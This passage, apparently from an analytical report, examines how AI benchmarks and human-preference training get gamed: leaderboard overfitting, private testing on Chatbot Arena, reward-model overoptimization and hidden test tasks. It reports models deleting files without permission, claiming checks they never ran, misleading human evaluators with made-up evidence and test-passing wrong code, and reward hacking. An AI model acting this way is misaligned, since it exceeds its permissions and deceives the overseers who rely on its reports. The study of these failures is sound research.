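A stored set of human ratings would be as easy to attack as these archives, since a router only chooses between replies that people have already rated. The theorem also applies to human ratings, because it makes no assumption about who or what produced the scores. On LiveBench's 204 reused questions, about the number of open tasks in GDPval, the gap exceeded 10 points after 2,048 submissions. If people rate each new submission from scratch, as in GDPval, an attacker can exploit only luck in which tasks were chosen.

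Models may also set fewer distinct records on human ratings than the number of criteria suggests. People who like a reply may rate it highly on everything, and they often can't tell models apart on a particular quality. In the study by Petrova and colleagues, 65% of comparisons on trust and safety were ties, compared with 10% for the overall verdict. Allouah and Duchi don't yet know whether a method could need less data when the submitted models turn out to set few records.

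### What an overseer loses by publishing one number

An organizer can avoid this problem by fixing one set of weights and publishing only the combined score. The leaderboard then has one record to beat, however many criteria go into the score, and the log k rate applies again.

But a single number hides trade-offs that may matter a great deal to an overseer. A model can offset a loss in safety with a more pleasant style and still rise in the ranking. Someone who saw only the Mistral model's fluidity ranking would not guess that it came twelfth on trust and safety. An overall human vote has the same weakness, even without explicit weights. Arena describes votes and factual accuracy as "largely orthogonal", and found that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and Baidu's ERNIE 5.1 dropped heavily as accuracy counted for more. Developers also can't tell from a combined score what to fix.

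The theorem limits only what developers may learn, so an overseer could record scores on all the criteria, publish one score during development, and release the rest on a few fixed dates. This works only as long as the overseer's decisions don't reveal the unpublished scores. If a regulator rejects a model for poor safety, for example, the developer learns one bit about the safety score and may well submit again.

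The organizer could also publish the record on each criterion separately and not rank mixtures of criteria. Capacity then grows only in proportion to the number of criteria, so reaching the √k rate takes on the order of k criteria instead of log k. But the organizer would have to withhold the record-holders' scores on the other criteria, because anyone with the full profiles could work out the mixtures. A company that needs a model both accurate and safe would then learn which model is most accurate and which is safest, but not which offers the best balance.

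## Private testing against human votes on Chatbot Arena

The attacks on HELM and LiveBench reused stored scores. Arena, a website that opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and later became LMArena, collects new votes from visitors every day, so developers cannot overfit to a fixed set of judgments as they can in a Kaggle contest. But a company can test many versions of a model under code names, see how voters respond to each, and release only the best.

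Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that private testing had distorted the rankings. Many of them work for Cohere, whose models compete on Arena. Arena published a reply disputing most of their claims. The two sides' estimates of how much private testing can raise a score ranged from about 11 points to more than 100.

### From votes to a rating

Visitors vote for one of two anonymous replies or declare a tie. Simply counting wins would favor models that happened to meet weak opponents. Arena therefore uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that also serves to rank players in sports and online games. It gives each model a single rating R, and the probability that model i beats model j depends only on the difference between their ratings:

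P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rⱼ − Rᵢ)/400))

A 100-point lead corresponds to winning 64% of votes, and a 400-point lead to ten-to-one odds of winning. Arena's software searches for the ratings that make the recorded votes most probable.

The method can rank models that have never been compared directly. If A beats B in 64% of votes and B beats C in 64%, then A gets a rating 200 points above C's and should beat it 76% of the time. This greatly reduces the number of votes needed, but it works only if a chain of votes connects all the models and visitors keep asking for roughly the same things. In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, four models competed on two kinds of task, and one kind gradually replaced the other. Retiring one model halfway through produced a completely different final ranking than keeping all four.

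Each rating also has random error. After n votes against evenly matched opponents, the standard error is about 347/√n points, which is 11.0 points for 1,000 votes and 6.3 for 3,000. The 95% margins are about ±22 and ±12 points. A 12-point lead corresponds to winning 51.7% of votes, so many models near the top of the table are hard to tell apart.

### A leaderboard with paying customers

Arena had collected over three million votes by the spring of 2025. By June 2026 the total had passed ten million (Constantin, 2026, *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*). On November 22, 2026, Arena's *Coding Index* (2026), which ranks AI agents, covered 1,064,228 sessions and 69 models.

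The programmer Simon Willison wrote in 2025 that investors were judging billions of dollars of investment by Arena's scores. In September 2025, Arena began selling AI Evaluations, a service that gives businesses detailed analyses drawn from its users' activity. Its customers include some AI developers whose models Arena ranks. Within eight months, the service was bringing in revenue at a rate of $100 million a year. *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) reports that investors put another $200 million into Arena in October 2026, at a valuation of $3.1 billion.

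Along with the funding, Arena announced its Alignment Index, which measures how closely AI agents' actions match what people intended. The first edition compared 27 models across 90,000 real agent sessions, an average of about 3,300 per model. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 were among the highest scorers, and newer generations did better than older ones. Even the best models sometimes deleted files without permission or claimed to have run checks they had never run.

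Real sessions keep supplying new tasks, as votes do, but some of Arena's newer tests use a fixed set of tasks. 凤凰网's *Arena首份智能体安全榜* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes an agent safety ranking that Arena published on December 3. Arena picked 735 dangerous requests from 180,000 real conversations and gave each request five times to each of 15 open-weight models, which anyone can download. AI models graded the results, and no human votes go into the ranking. On average, the models complied in about 15% of runs, and they complied at least once in five tries with 28.8% of the requests. If Arena reuses the same 735 requests, developers could overfit to them as they could to any other holdout.

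### Code names in early 2025

Singh and colleagues could not look up who was testing what, so they asked the models. Between January and March 2025, they ran a script that started about 150 Arena conversations a day, 5,864 in all. It asked both models who they were, followed up with a trivial question such as the capital of England, and voted for a tie. (Arena discards votes from conversations in which a model gives away its identity, so the script did not affect the ratings.)

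The researchers used the answers to link 64 unreleased models to ten developers, but could not identify the developers of 14 more. On the main leaderboard, Meta had 27 private variants in the run-up to releasing Llama 4, Google had ten and Amazon had seven. Meta had 16 more on a separate leaderboard for models that interpret images. The researchers found no private variants from academic labs.

Asking a model who made it is an imperfect way to identify its developer. Several of Arena's own experimental systems, which pass each prompt to another model, answered that they were ChatGPT or a Google model. A few of the variants credited to Meta named their maker only once or twice in the whole sample, but most did so at least a dozen times. Arena didn't contest the count of 27 in its reply.

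Arena disputed the charge of favoritism. It replied that any developer may test as many private variants as the system can handle, and that its policy had been public since March 2024. It also said it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. Singh and colleagues say they learned of the practice only when they questioned Arena about something else in late 2024, and that their own private tests were experiments for the paper. Both accounts can be true, since private testing may be open to every developer while only a few large companies know how to use it.

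### The luck of the best variant

Suppose a company submits N variants that voters like equally well and keeps the one with the highest rating. The measured ratings still differ because each has its own random error, so the company keeps the variant with the highest error. If F(x) is the probability that a single error is below x, then the probability that all N errors are below x is F(x)^N. This is the distribution of the highest error, and its average is above zero whenever N is at least two. For errors that follow a bell curve, that average is 0.56 standard errors for two variants, about 2.0 for 27 and 2.25 for 50.

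Multiplying by the standard error of a rating gives the selection bias in points:

| Equal variants tested | Average luck of the best | After 1,000 votes each | After 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 standard errors | 6 points | 4 points |
| 3 | 0.85 | 9 points | 5 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 points | 14 points |

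Tripling the votes reduces the bias by 42% in every row of the table. Adding variants increases the bias most when there are few of them. At 1,000 votes, going from one variant to three adds nine points, while going from 27 to 50 adds about three.

Arena estimated that picking the highest scorer among 50 equally good variants, with 3,000 votes each, would raise the score by around 11 points through luck alone. Singh and colleagues got 17.7 points using the approximation √(2 ln N), which is too high when the number of variants, N, is this small. The exact calculation gives 14. The two sides therefore largely agree on how much luck adds. A gain of this size corresponds to winning 52% of votes instead of 50%.

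The much larger figures come from simulations in which the variants really differ. The revised paper gives a gain of about 50 points for 20 variants in its main text and an appendix, but still gives about 100 points for ten in a summary box. Arena objected that the original graph only showed numbers drawn from a bell curve centered on 1,200, whose width the researchers had chosen. The gain does depend on that width. A gain of 50 points from 20 variants requires measured ratings with a standard deviation of about 27 points, and a gain of 100 from ten requires about 65. Nobody outside Meta knows how widely the ratings of its 27 variants varied.

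Counting all of such a gain as bias is also misleading. In one of the paper's examples, the variants' true ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points, and the company tests 50 variants with 3,000 votes each. The best measured rating is then about 47 points above the average variant by exact calculation (the paper's approximation gives 56). Noise makes up about 9% of the total variance, so luck accounts for the same share of the gain, or about four points. The other 43 points reflect voters' real preference for that variant over the average one. With 1,000 votes each, luck would account for 12 points out of 51.

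Singh and colleagues call this a selection bias that persists however many votes come in. Arena answered that any sizable gain must come from a better model, and that a good test should help developers find their best one. Arena has the stronger statistical case, because the 43 points would appear again in new votes from the same kind of visitor.

The complaint about fairness still holds, however. In another of the paper's simulations, a company with generally weaker models tests several in private and publishes the best, while a company with generally stronger models publishes the only one it tested. The weaker company's model ranks higher. The leaderboard then correctly ranks the two published models but is a poor indication of which company generally builds better ones.

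### Cohere's experiment on the live site

In March 2025, the Cohere team tested the effect selection could have in practice by submitting two copies of the same model, Aya Vision 8B, without telling Arena that they were identical. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four other models scored between them.

Arena replied that the copies' 95% intervals, each roughly 21 points either way, overlap, so the scores give no evidence of a real difference. That is correct, since two identical models with intervals this wide would score at least 17 points apart about a quarter of the time. But a company that could publish either score would choose 1069, and the leaderboard would show a gain where there was none. This problem doesn't depend on the copies differing in quality, which nobody claimed. On average, the better of two such scores would be about six points too high.

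The team also submitted two versions of a larger model, Aya Vision 32B, both of which had been finalists for release. They scored 1059 and 1097, with nine other models between them. The intervals again overlap slightly, but the gap is about 2.2 times its standard error. If the versions were equally good, chance would produce a gap that large only about 3% of the time. However, Singh and colleagues describe the two scores as the extremes of those they observed, which makes luck a more plausible explanation than the 3% suggests.

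If most of the 38 points are real, a developer with two good candidates gains far more by letting Arena's voters choose between them than by exploiting noise. The two versions had done well on different internal tests, and a private trial on Arena would have made the developer more likely to choose the one that better suited Arena's visitors.

### Conversations as training data

Private testing also gives a developer data from users' conversations. A company that hosts its own model receives every prompt that Arena sends to that model. Under the rules of the time, developers whose models were hosted elsewhere could request only 20% of their models' data. When Cohere went from one private variant to three, the share of Arena's prompts that it collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

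Singh and colleagues estimate that, over the whole period, OpenAI received 20.4% of the data, Google 19.2%, and 83 open-weight models together 29.7%. Arena objected to an earlier statement that open models had received only 8.8%, and put their share at 40.9%. The disagreement is mostly about which models count as open. The revised paper assigns 8.9% to models with fully open licenses and counts downloadable models with more restrictive licenses, such as Llama, separately as open-weight. Together, the two groups received 38.6%, which is close to Arena's figure.

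Arena also showed some models much more often than others. On its busiest day in the sample, one of Google's private variants appeared in 52 of the 152 conversations the script collected (34%). The highest daily figure for the startup Reka was 3.3%. Both figures are the largest from many small daily samples, so selection biases them upward. But Arena confirmed the general pattern and said it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience.

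These conversations are more useful to a developer the more next month's prompts resemble last month's. Among 197,217 single-prompt conversations that reached Cohere between November 2024 and April 2025, about a fifth of each month's prompts were duplicates or near-duplicates, and 7.3% of December's prompts came up again word for word in January. The mix also changed over time, with prompts in languages other than English rising from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. Recent data is therefore more useful than old data, and a company that always has a model on the site gets a steady supply of it.

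To measure the benefit, the researchers fine-tuned a small Cohere model three times, each time with different training data. They compared each version with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena, and also tested each version on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam.

| Share of Arena data in training | Wins against Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|
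| None | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while general knowledge stayed flat or declined slightly. The gains on Arena-style prompts didn't carry over to a different kind of test, so this is a good example of specializing to the tested tasks.

Arena pointed out that no people had judged the replies. ArenaHard is a fixed set of prompts, and an AI model, here OpenAI's GPT-4o, picks the winning replies. Singh and colleagues note that ArenaHard rankings have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's own. But that correlation comes from models built in the usual ways, and it may not hold for a model trained on data chosen to match the test. AI judges also prefer their own responses 70% more often than people do, as Arena reported in September 2026. The experiment therefore doesn't show how many points the extra data would have added with human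 voters.

Arena's later work with image generators is more direct evidence. In October 2026 it described a training method that used five million of its own votes and lifted an open image model, FLUX.2-dev, to second place on Arena's live ranking of image generators, which is based on human votes. The votes were only part of the method, since the team also rewarded images for meeting explicit criteria, and images may be easier than text to tune to voters' tastes.

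### What the critics asked for and what changed

Singh and colleagues made five recommendations. The policy that Arena updated on April 30, 2026, titled Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, adopts one of them outright and takes a different approach to most of the rest:

| Request in 2025 | Policy in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish the score of every tested variant, with no retractions | Arena sends the results for unreleased models privately to the developer, who may also withdraw a model early |
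| Limit private variants, for example to three at a time per company | No fixed cap; developers may test as many as the system can handle |
| Retire equal shares of proprietary, open-weight and open-source models | Arena may retire models at its discretion, for instance when a newer version exists |
| Choose pairs of models so as to reduce uncertainty fastest | Public models usually have equal chances, with more votes for new and leading ones |
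| List every retired model | Arena keeps a public list |

Arena devised its main safeguard itself. If a company tests a model anonymously and later releases it, Arena marks the score as preliminary until enough votes have come in after the release. In its 2025 reply, Arena promised this only for companies that tested more than ten models in parallel, and set the required number of votes at 2,000. The 2026 policy extends the rule to every model tested this way but no longer specifies a number.

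Votes gathered after the company has chosen a variant work well against lucky scores, because their errors are as likely to be negative as positive. Suppose the winner of 27 equally good variants has 1,000 votes and a bias of 22 points. If Arena then gathers 2,000 new votes and discards the old ones, the expected bias is zero. If it pools them, the old votes make up a third of the total and the bias falls to about seven points. The policy doesn't specify which Arena does. Either is better than giving all 27 variants 3,000 votes from the start, which would take 54,000 extra votes instead of 2,000 and still leave a bias of 13 points.

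Under Arena's policy, neither Arena nor the company can stop the test of a public model once it begins, and Arena publishes the score at the end. Without this rule, a company could watch the new votes come in and pull the model before they counted, which would defeat the safeguard. A company can still release a slightly different model a month later and try again, but only in public.

However, a preliminary score can influence press coverage before the fresh votes arrive. A new model gets most of its coverage on the day of release, when its score may rest on as few as 1,000 votes. A cap of three variants would keep the bias on that day to about nine points, compared with 22 for 27 variants. The cap would also limit how much of volunteers' time one company can use for its private research.

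The critics' other main request is to publish all the scores. Readers could then see that a company had tried 27 variants and discount its top score accordingly, though that score would still be biased. Rivals would see the scores too, but could do little with them without access to the models.

The policy still allows Arena to share conversations from private tests with the developers to help them improve their models. A company testing 27 variants with 1,000 votes each could collect about 27,000 conversations, which are far more informative than 27 ratings. Arena's rules also let a company test under code names, which gives it the advantage that Baidu sought when it broke ImageNet's rules by using extra accounts.

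### Second place for a different Llama

Meta's Llama 4 release in April 2025 shows the limits of fresh votes. The conference version of *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports, without naming Meta, that the company published a model that ranked second on Arena after testing its 27 private variants. The model was an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta had tuned for conversation, and it differed from the version people could download. Arena said at the time that Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customized to appeal to voters. When Arena tested the downloadable version, it ranked only about 32nd.

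Luck cannot explain a difference of 30 places. The best of 27 equally good variants gains about 22 points by chance after 1,000 votes, and in Cohere's experiment only nine other models fell within a gap of 38 points. The experimental version would probably have ranked high again with fresh votes, since Arena's visitors preferred its replies.

Arena's 2026 policy addresses the swap by requiring a company that shows a model on Arena before its general release to confirm in writing that the tested and released versions are identical. Arena removes the model if they differ. But a company may still tune a model for Arena's voters and then release the same model. The model would keep its rank, and people who rely on the leaderboard would get a product shaped by the preferences of the site's visitors.

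Singh and colleagues note that Arena's visitors lean toward software developers and like to pose puzzles and math problems. A sample of 33,000 Arena conversations had dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none about Chaucer. At the time of the study, Arena also cut off prompts at 12,000 characters, so nobody could ask for help with a long contract or report. A model could therefore get worse at handling long documents without losing votes. Many prompts also recur from month to month, so new votes often judge answers to old prompts.

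More votes also can't show whether the experimental Maverick was better to talk to or only seemed better, because new visitors would probably misjudge it in the same ways as earlier ones.

A different set of judges could help show whether a company had specialized its model for Arena's visitors. Such a model might do less well with the participants whom Petrova and colleagues recruited from the general public. If its lead shrank with those participants by more than its rivals' leads did, that would point to specialization. To find out whether the voters had been fooled, the organizer would need to check the replies themselves, as Arena does for factual claims in its accuracy ranking.

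## Reward models trained on a fixed stock of human preferences

Arena's voters judge finished chatbots, but developers also use human votes to train new ones. Training requires a verdict on every reply the chatbot tries out, which is far more than people can supply. Developers therefore build a reward model, which predicts how much people would like a reply, and train the chatbot on its predictions:

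1. People compare pairs of replies to the same prompt and choose the better one in each pair.
2. The developer adapts a language model to give each reply a single number, and adjusts it until the replies people chose tend to get the higher numbers. If two replies score r₁ and r₂, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first is 1/(1 + e^(r₂ − r₁)), which is Arena's rating formula on a different scale.
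3. The chatbot writes new replies, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of reply more likely.

People take part only in the first step, and the developer can run the third for as long as they like. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) scored more than a million replies with each of their reward models, including one trained on only 600 comparisons.

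Those million scores contain no more information about people's preferences than the 600 comparisons did, but they do expose the reward model's errors. Training moves the chatbot toward replies that the reward model overrates, which may be quite unlike any that people compared. A reward model can therefore predict new votes on ordinary replies well and still be a poor guide for training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls this a central tension of the method, because developers first estimate the objective from data and then optimize it adaptively.

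### A score that rises and then falls

The classic measurement comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Human labels would have cost too much, so the team used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. It labeled 100,000 pairs of replies, and the team trained much smaller reward models on 90,000 of them. They then optimized a chatbot against each small model and checked the results with the gold one.

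They optimized in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the chatbot writes n replies and the developer keeps the one with the highest reward-model score. In reinforcement learning, the scores change the chatbot itself. Both methods move it away from its original behavior, and the team measured how far with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. This is zero if both versions give every reply the same probability, and it grows as they diverge. For best-of-n it is about ln n − (n − 1)/n. With d as the square root of the divergence, these curves fitted the gain in gold score:

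- Best-of-n: d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: d(α − β ln d)

α sets how fast true quality rises at first, and β sets how fast the reward model's errors cancel the gain. The team chose the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, and that curve then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β). With α = 1 and β = 0.25, chosen here only for illustration, it works out as follows:

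| Replies to choose from (n) | Distance d | Gain in true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 148 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Choosing from 60,000 replies is then about as good as choosing from four or five. The reward model's own score keeps rising roughly in proportion to d, so a developer who watches only that score sees steady progress.

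One of the team's prompts was a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. With ten replies to choose from, the reward model picked "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. With 100, it picked a description of a tornado. It scored this reply almost four times as high as the sponge, but the gold score was −0.34. With 30,000, it picked a reply about potholes, and the gold score rose to 0.55. Results for single prompts are noisy, and the smooth rise and fall in gold score appears only in averages over many prompts.

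The fall in true quality requires the reward model's errors to grow as replies become more unusual. If the errors were normally distributed and constant in size, ordinary selection bias would make part of each gain luck, as with Arena's private variants, but true quality would keep rising. Gao and colleagues give the example of length. If longer replies were usually better among those that people compared, a reward model may keep giving higher scores to longer replies well past the point where length helps. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had come to give high scores to replies containing apologies.

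### How much more data helps

The reward models in the 2022 study predicted preferences little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Training on the same comparisons four times instead of once did not help, but collecting four times as many did. Above that threshold, more data raised the gold score and reduced overoptimization.

The benefit grows slowly with the number of comparisons, however. Aouad and colleagues explain why with a simple model in which each reply's quality is drawn independently from a bell curve. M comparisons cover at most 2M replies, and the developer knows nothing about the rest. So the developer can do no better than pick the best of those 2M replies, which is at most about √(2 ln 2M) standard deviations above average. This limit is 3.8 standard deviations for 600 comparisons and 5.2 for 300,000, so 500 times as much data raises it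 by only 37%.

Real reward models can generalize to replies nobody compared, but the peak gains in the team's experiments followed much the same pattern. For the smallest reward models, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gains and a curve in log M explained 99.0%, compared with 80.3% for a curve in √M. The data therefore show that the gains grow slowly, but don't quite settle which of the first two curves they follow. The labels came from a large reward model instead of people, though the pattern persisted when the team used noisy preferences that reversed about a third of the labels.

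More data also reduces the share of the apparent gain that is false. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) treated the average score of two larger "gold" models as true quality, and used it to label comparisons for training small reward models and to check the results. When reward models trained on 5,000 comparisons were used to pick the best of 64 replies, 42% of the gain in their scores did not appear in the gold score. This share fell to 25% with 20,000 comparisons and 17% with 80,000.

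### Drift penalties, ensembles and fresh labels

Developers commonly subtract a penalty from the reward as the chatbot drifts from its original behavior. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the penalty worked like stopping training early, because the gold score at any given distance from the original behavior was no better with the penalty than without it. Stopping early is still useful to a developer who cannot see when the gold score peaks. Wang and colleagues used such a penalty in reinforcement learning runs, and true quality mostly leveled off instead of collapsing. But the reward model's score kept rising, and by the end 41% to 66% of its gain did not appear in the gold models' scores.

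Another remedy is an ensemble, in which the developer trains several reward models and uses their average or lowest score. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) proposed combining ensembles with cautious optimization. Ensembles help when the reward models overrate different replies, but not when they share a mistake. When Wang and colleagues used the lower score from two reward models built on different base models, AI judges preferred the trained model's replies to the original model's 61.4% of the time, compared with 66.6% without the ensemble. A penalty on long replies did even worse, at 60.4%.

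Fresh labels work better because they cover the replies the chatbot has started to write. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of training. In each round, they collected preferences on the latest chatbot's replies to 1,000 prompts, trained a new reward model and optimized against it. With a single round, the gold score eventually dropped below its starting level. After four rounds, it stayed positive even when the chatbot had moved far from the original model, if each round restarted from that model.

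Pooling the labels from all rounds gave the best results. But a reward model trained only on the newest labels also did much better than the first one with no more data, so the freshness of the labels mattered as well as their number. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds. Gao and colleagues had predicted such a slowdown. Their formula gives k rounds an extra gain proportional to ln k, so the fourth round adds less than half as much as the second. Averaging the reward models from different rounds helped little, except when the models were larger.

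Developers can also collect labels continuously and choose the comparisons that would be most informative for the reward model. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) reports that this method needs fewer than 20,000 labels to match ordinary training on 200,000. The paper projects that a million labels would match ordinary training on a billion, but this extrapolates far beyond its data.

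Wang and colleagues tried spot checks during training. For a random share of replies, the gold score replaced the reward model's score, with a penalty if the reward model had overrated the reply by too much. They scaled the penalty so that its expected size was the same at every checking rate. Checking 20% of replies raised the win rate to 71.4%, while checking 2% with penalties ten times as large barely helped, at 67.2%. When they instead checked the replies on which two reward models disagreed most, the win rate rose to 73.1%, though the difference from random checks could be chance. Slightly more replies than expected fell just below the threshold for a check, which hints that the chatbot adapted to this rule.

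A training run had 307,200 replies, so checking 20% of them took about 61,000 gold scores, and the targeted checks took about 25,000. The reward model was trained on only 3,000 comparisons. If people did the checking at these rates, the developer would pay for many more judgments than the original stock contained.

### When people approve wrong answers

All these experiments treat the gold model's verdicts as correct, but the people whose preferences train a real reward model also make mistakes. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* tested how often trained models exploit those mistakes. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators hired through the freelancing site Upwork had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, ten students with programming experience had ten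 minutes to decide whether a program was correct and could run it on their own test cases.

The researchers then took the problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, and counted how often evaluators approved its answer:

| Task and training signal | Wrong answers approved before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model built for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
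| Questions, reward model trained on Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, passing the two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The training signal for programming imitated the evaluators, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. After training, the model wrote wrong programs that were harder to read and could still pass every test an evaluator tried. On the passages, it made up more convincing evidence. The students spent slightly longer on each program after the model's training than before, so their extra mistakes did not come from less effort.

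Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, raise serious doubts about how typical these results are. They found that the original training code cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from what was left. The reward model did not receive the passage at all, so it could reward only arguments that sounded good. When they repeated the Arena-vote version with full passages, a newer base model and some smaller changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original study it had stayed at about 50%. When they kept the newer model but cut the passages short again and hid them from the reward model, accuracy remained close to chance.

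Chandna and colleagues re-ran only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human evaluations, so the original study still shows that training can make people approve more wrong answers. But it probably overstates how much this happens when the reward model has the information it needs. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found a similar pattern in other tasks. Training on feedback raised the share of replies with a perfect rating to more than 80%, and also led to more empty rhetoric, unverified claims and true but misleading statements.

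### Why more votes do not correct a shared mistake

Gao and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which people trained a simulated robot hand by comparing videos, and the hand learned to look as if it were grasping a ball. A second camera angle might have helped, but more people watching the same videos probably would not have.

Adding noise to results, limiting queries and collecting fresh votes do not correct a bias in the voters' preferences. Suppose 60% of voters prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one. Adding noise to each result makes this preference harder to detect, but the noise averages out over many comparisons. A query limit slows a developer only a little, because a few results are enough to suggest that confidence wins, and the developer can learn the same thing from its own raters. With 1,000 fresh votes, the wrong answer will still get between 57% and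 63% of them in 19 cases out of 20.

Giving judges more information could change which answer the reward model favors. If only 30% of voters still preferred the wrong answer after seeing the source document, the reward model would favor the right one. A drop from 60% to 52% would not be enough, because the wrong answer would still win. The re-run with full passages is encouraging, since most of the gain in accuracy came from restoring the missing information. In the original study, models trained directly on correctness also misled evaluators far less often, but that training requires an answer key, which many real tasks lack. Extra tools aren't always enough either, as the students could run the programs and still approved nearly half of the wrong ones.

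### Many developers, one stock of preferences

Developers often reuse public collections of preferences or hire raters from similar pools. A mistake in the shared data can then affect many systems at once. Suppose three systems each answer 10% of questions wrong. If their errors are independent, all three are wrong on one question in 1,000. If they make exactly the same errors, all three are wrong on one in ten, and an overseer who compares their answers to catch mistakes would find no disagreement on those questions.

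Researchers have found flaws in widely used preference data that could spread in this way. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) examined the training data of popular reward models to find out why they favor flattering, wordy and vague replies. *One Bias After Another* (2026) points out that replies from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma models are common in public collections, including Arena's, so reward models trained on these collections may favor a familiar style over quality. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) argues that the replies in existing collections are too similar to reveal how people's preferences differ. Its team released 233,319 new comparisons from five countries, with replies generated to be more varied.

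The closest experiment on shared data had mixed results. Wang and colleagues trained reward models built on two different base models, Qwen and Llama, on comparisons from a single pool, then chose two that were equally accurate on held-out comparisons. Chatbots trained with the Qwen-based reward model invented details about nonexistent studies, laws and towns in 97% to 100% of test questions. Chatbots trained with the Llama-based one did so in 17% to 30%, but they left 67% to 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, typically explaining how to look up the answer instead.

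So shared data did not make the systems fail in the same way, and much of the difference seems to have come from the base model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found that reward models built on different base models had different biases even when they were trained on the same preference data. But the two reward models shared a weakness, because neither gave clearly lower scores to replies that accepted a user's wrong suggestion.

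Studies of finished systems find that different systems tend to make similar errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that on one leaderboard dataset, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes/no questions had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. Similar training on human feedback could explain these correlations, but so could overlapping web data and similar architectures.

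None of these studies compares systems trained on shared preferences with otherwise similar systems trained on separate ones, so there is no direct evidence of how much shared preferences contribute. An experiment could train several chatbots on one set of comparisons and several more on separate sets from different raters, then count, for each group, the questions on which every chatbot fails.

The overlap can also extend to the final check. Arena's voters supply preference data for training and then rank the resulting chatbots, so a system that has learned to exploit their mistakes is judged by the same kind of people. To get an independent verdict, an overseer would have to find out whose preferences the developers trained on and recruit judges who differ from those people in what they know or can look up.

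## Hidden and changing test tasks

Developers who know which tasks a test covers can specialize in those and neglect the rest, even without seeing any test items. A task is a kind of work, such as summarizing contracts, and an item is one question of that kind. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) points out that a task clear enough to test is also clear enough to train on, so practice items can closely resemble hidden ones.

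Suppose people need four skills from an AI system, and its score on each skill is the square root of the share of the training budget spent on that skill. An even split gives 50% on every skill. If a test covers only two of the skills, the developer can raise the test score to 71% by spending half the budget on each of those two, but the average over all four skills then falls to 35%.

Testing the same two skills with new items or new human votes would only confirm the 71%, because the system is that good at them. Adding noise to the scores would not hide which skills the test covers. To change what developers work on, the organizer has to change which skills they expect the test to cover.

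### A game between an evaluator and a developer

Truong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Evaluation*, model the problem as a game. An evaluator wants a system that does well on everything people need, and a developer wants a high score. The model has these parts:

- F is the set of all tasks that matter, and |F| is the number of them.
- μ gives each task a weight according to how often people need it.
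- The evaluator and the developer each know only some of the tasks in F. The developer may know tasks that the evaluator has missed, and doesn't know exactly which ones the evaluator has.

The evaluator announces how it will choose tasks and calculate the score. The developer then builds the system it expects to score highest, and the evaluator runs the test.

If the evaluator publishes a fixed set of tasks, the developer has no reason to work on any others. Truong and colleagues prove that no fixed set can guarantee that the developer builds the best system for society unless the evaluator knows every task. Their proof adds one important task outside the published set, on which a different system would do much better. This is a worst case, and a published test may work well if untested skills improve along with the tested ones.

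Alternatively, the evaluator can secretly pick one of the tasks it knows at random and score the system on that task alone. The developer then does best by maximizing its average score over all the tasks that might come up, weighted by how likely each one is. In the four-skill example, a developer who thinks all four skills are equally likely goes back to the even split. One who thinks the two known skills are twice as likely as the others spends 40% of the budget on each of those and 10% on each of the rest, which gives an average score of 47% over all four skills.

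The evaluator gets this benefit even though it cannot test the other two skills. The developer prepares for them only because, as far as it knows, the evaluator might test them. A developer who works out exactly what the evaluator knows will neglect them again.

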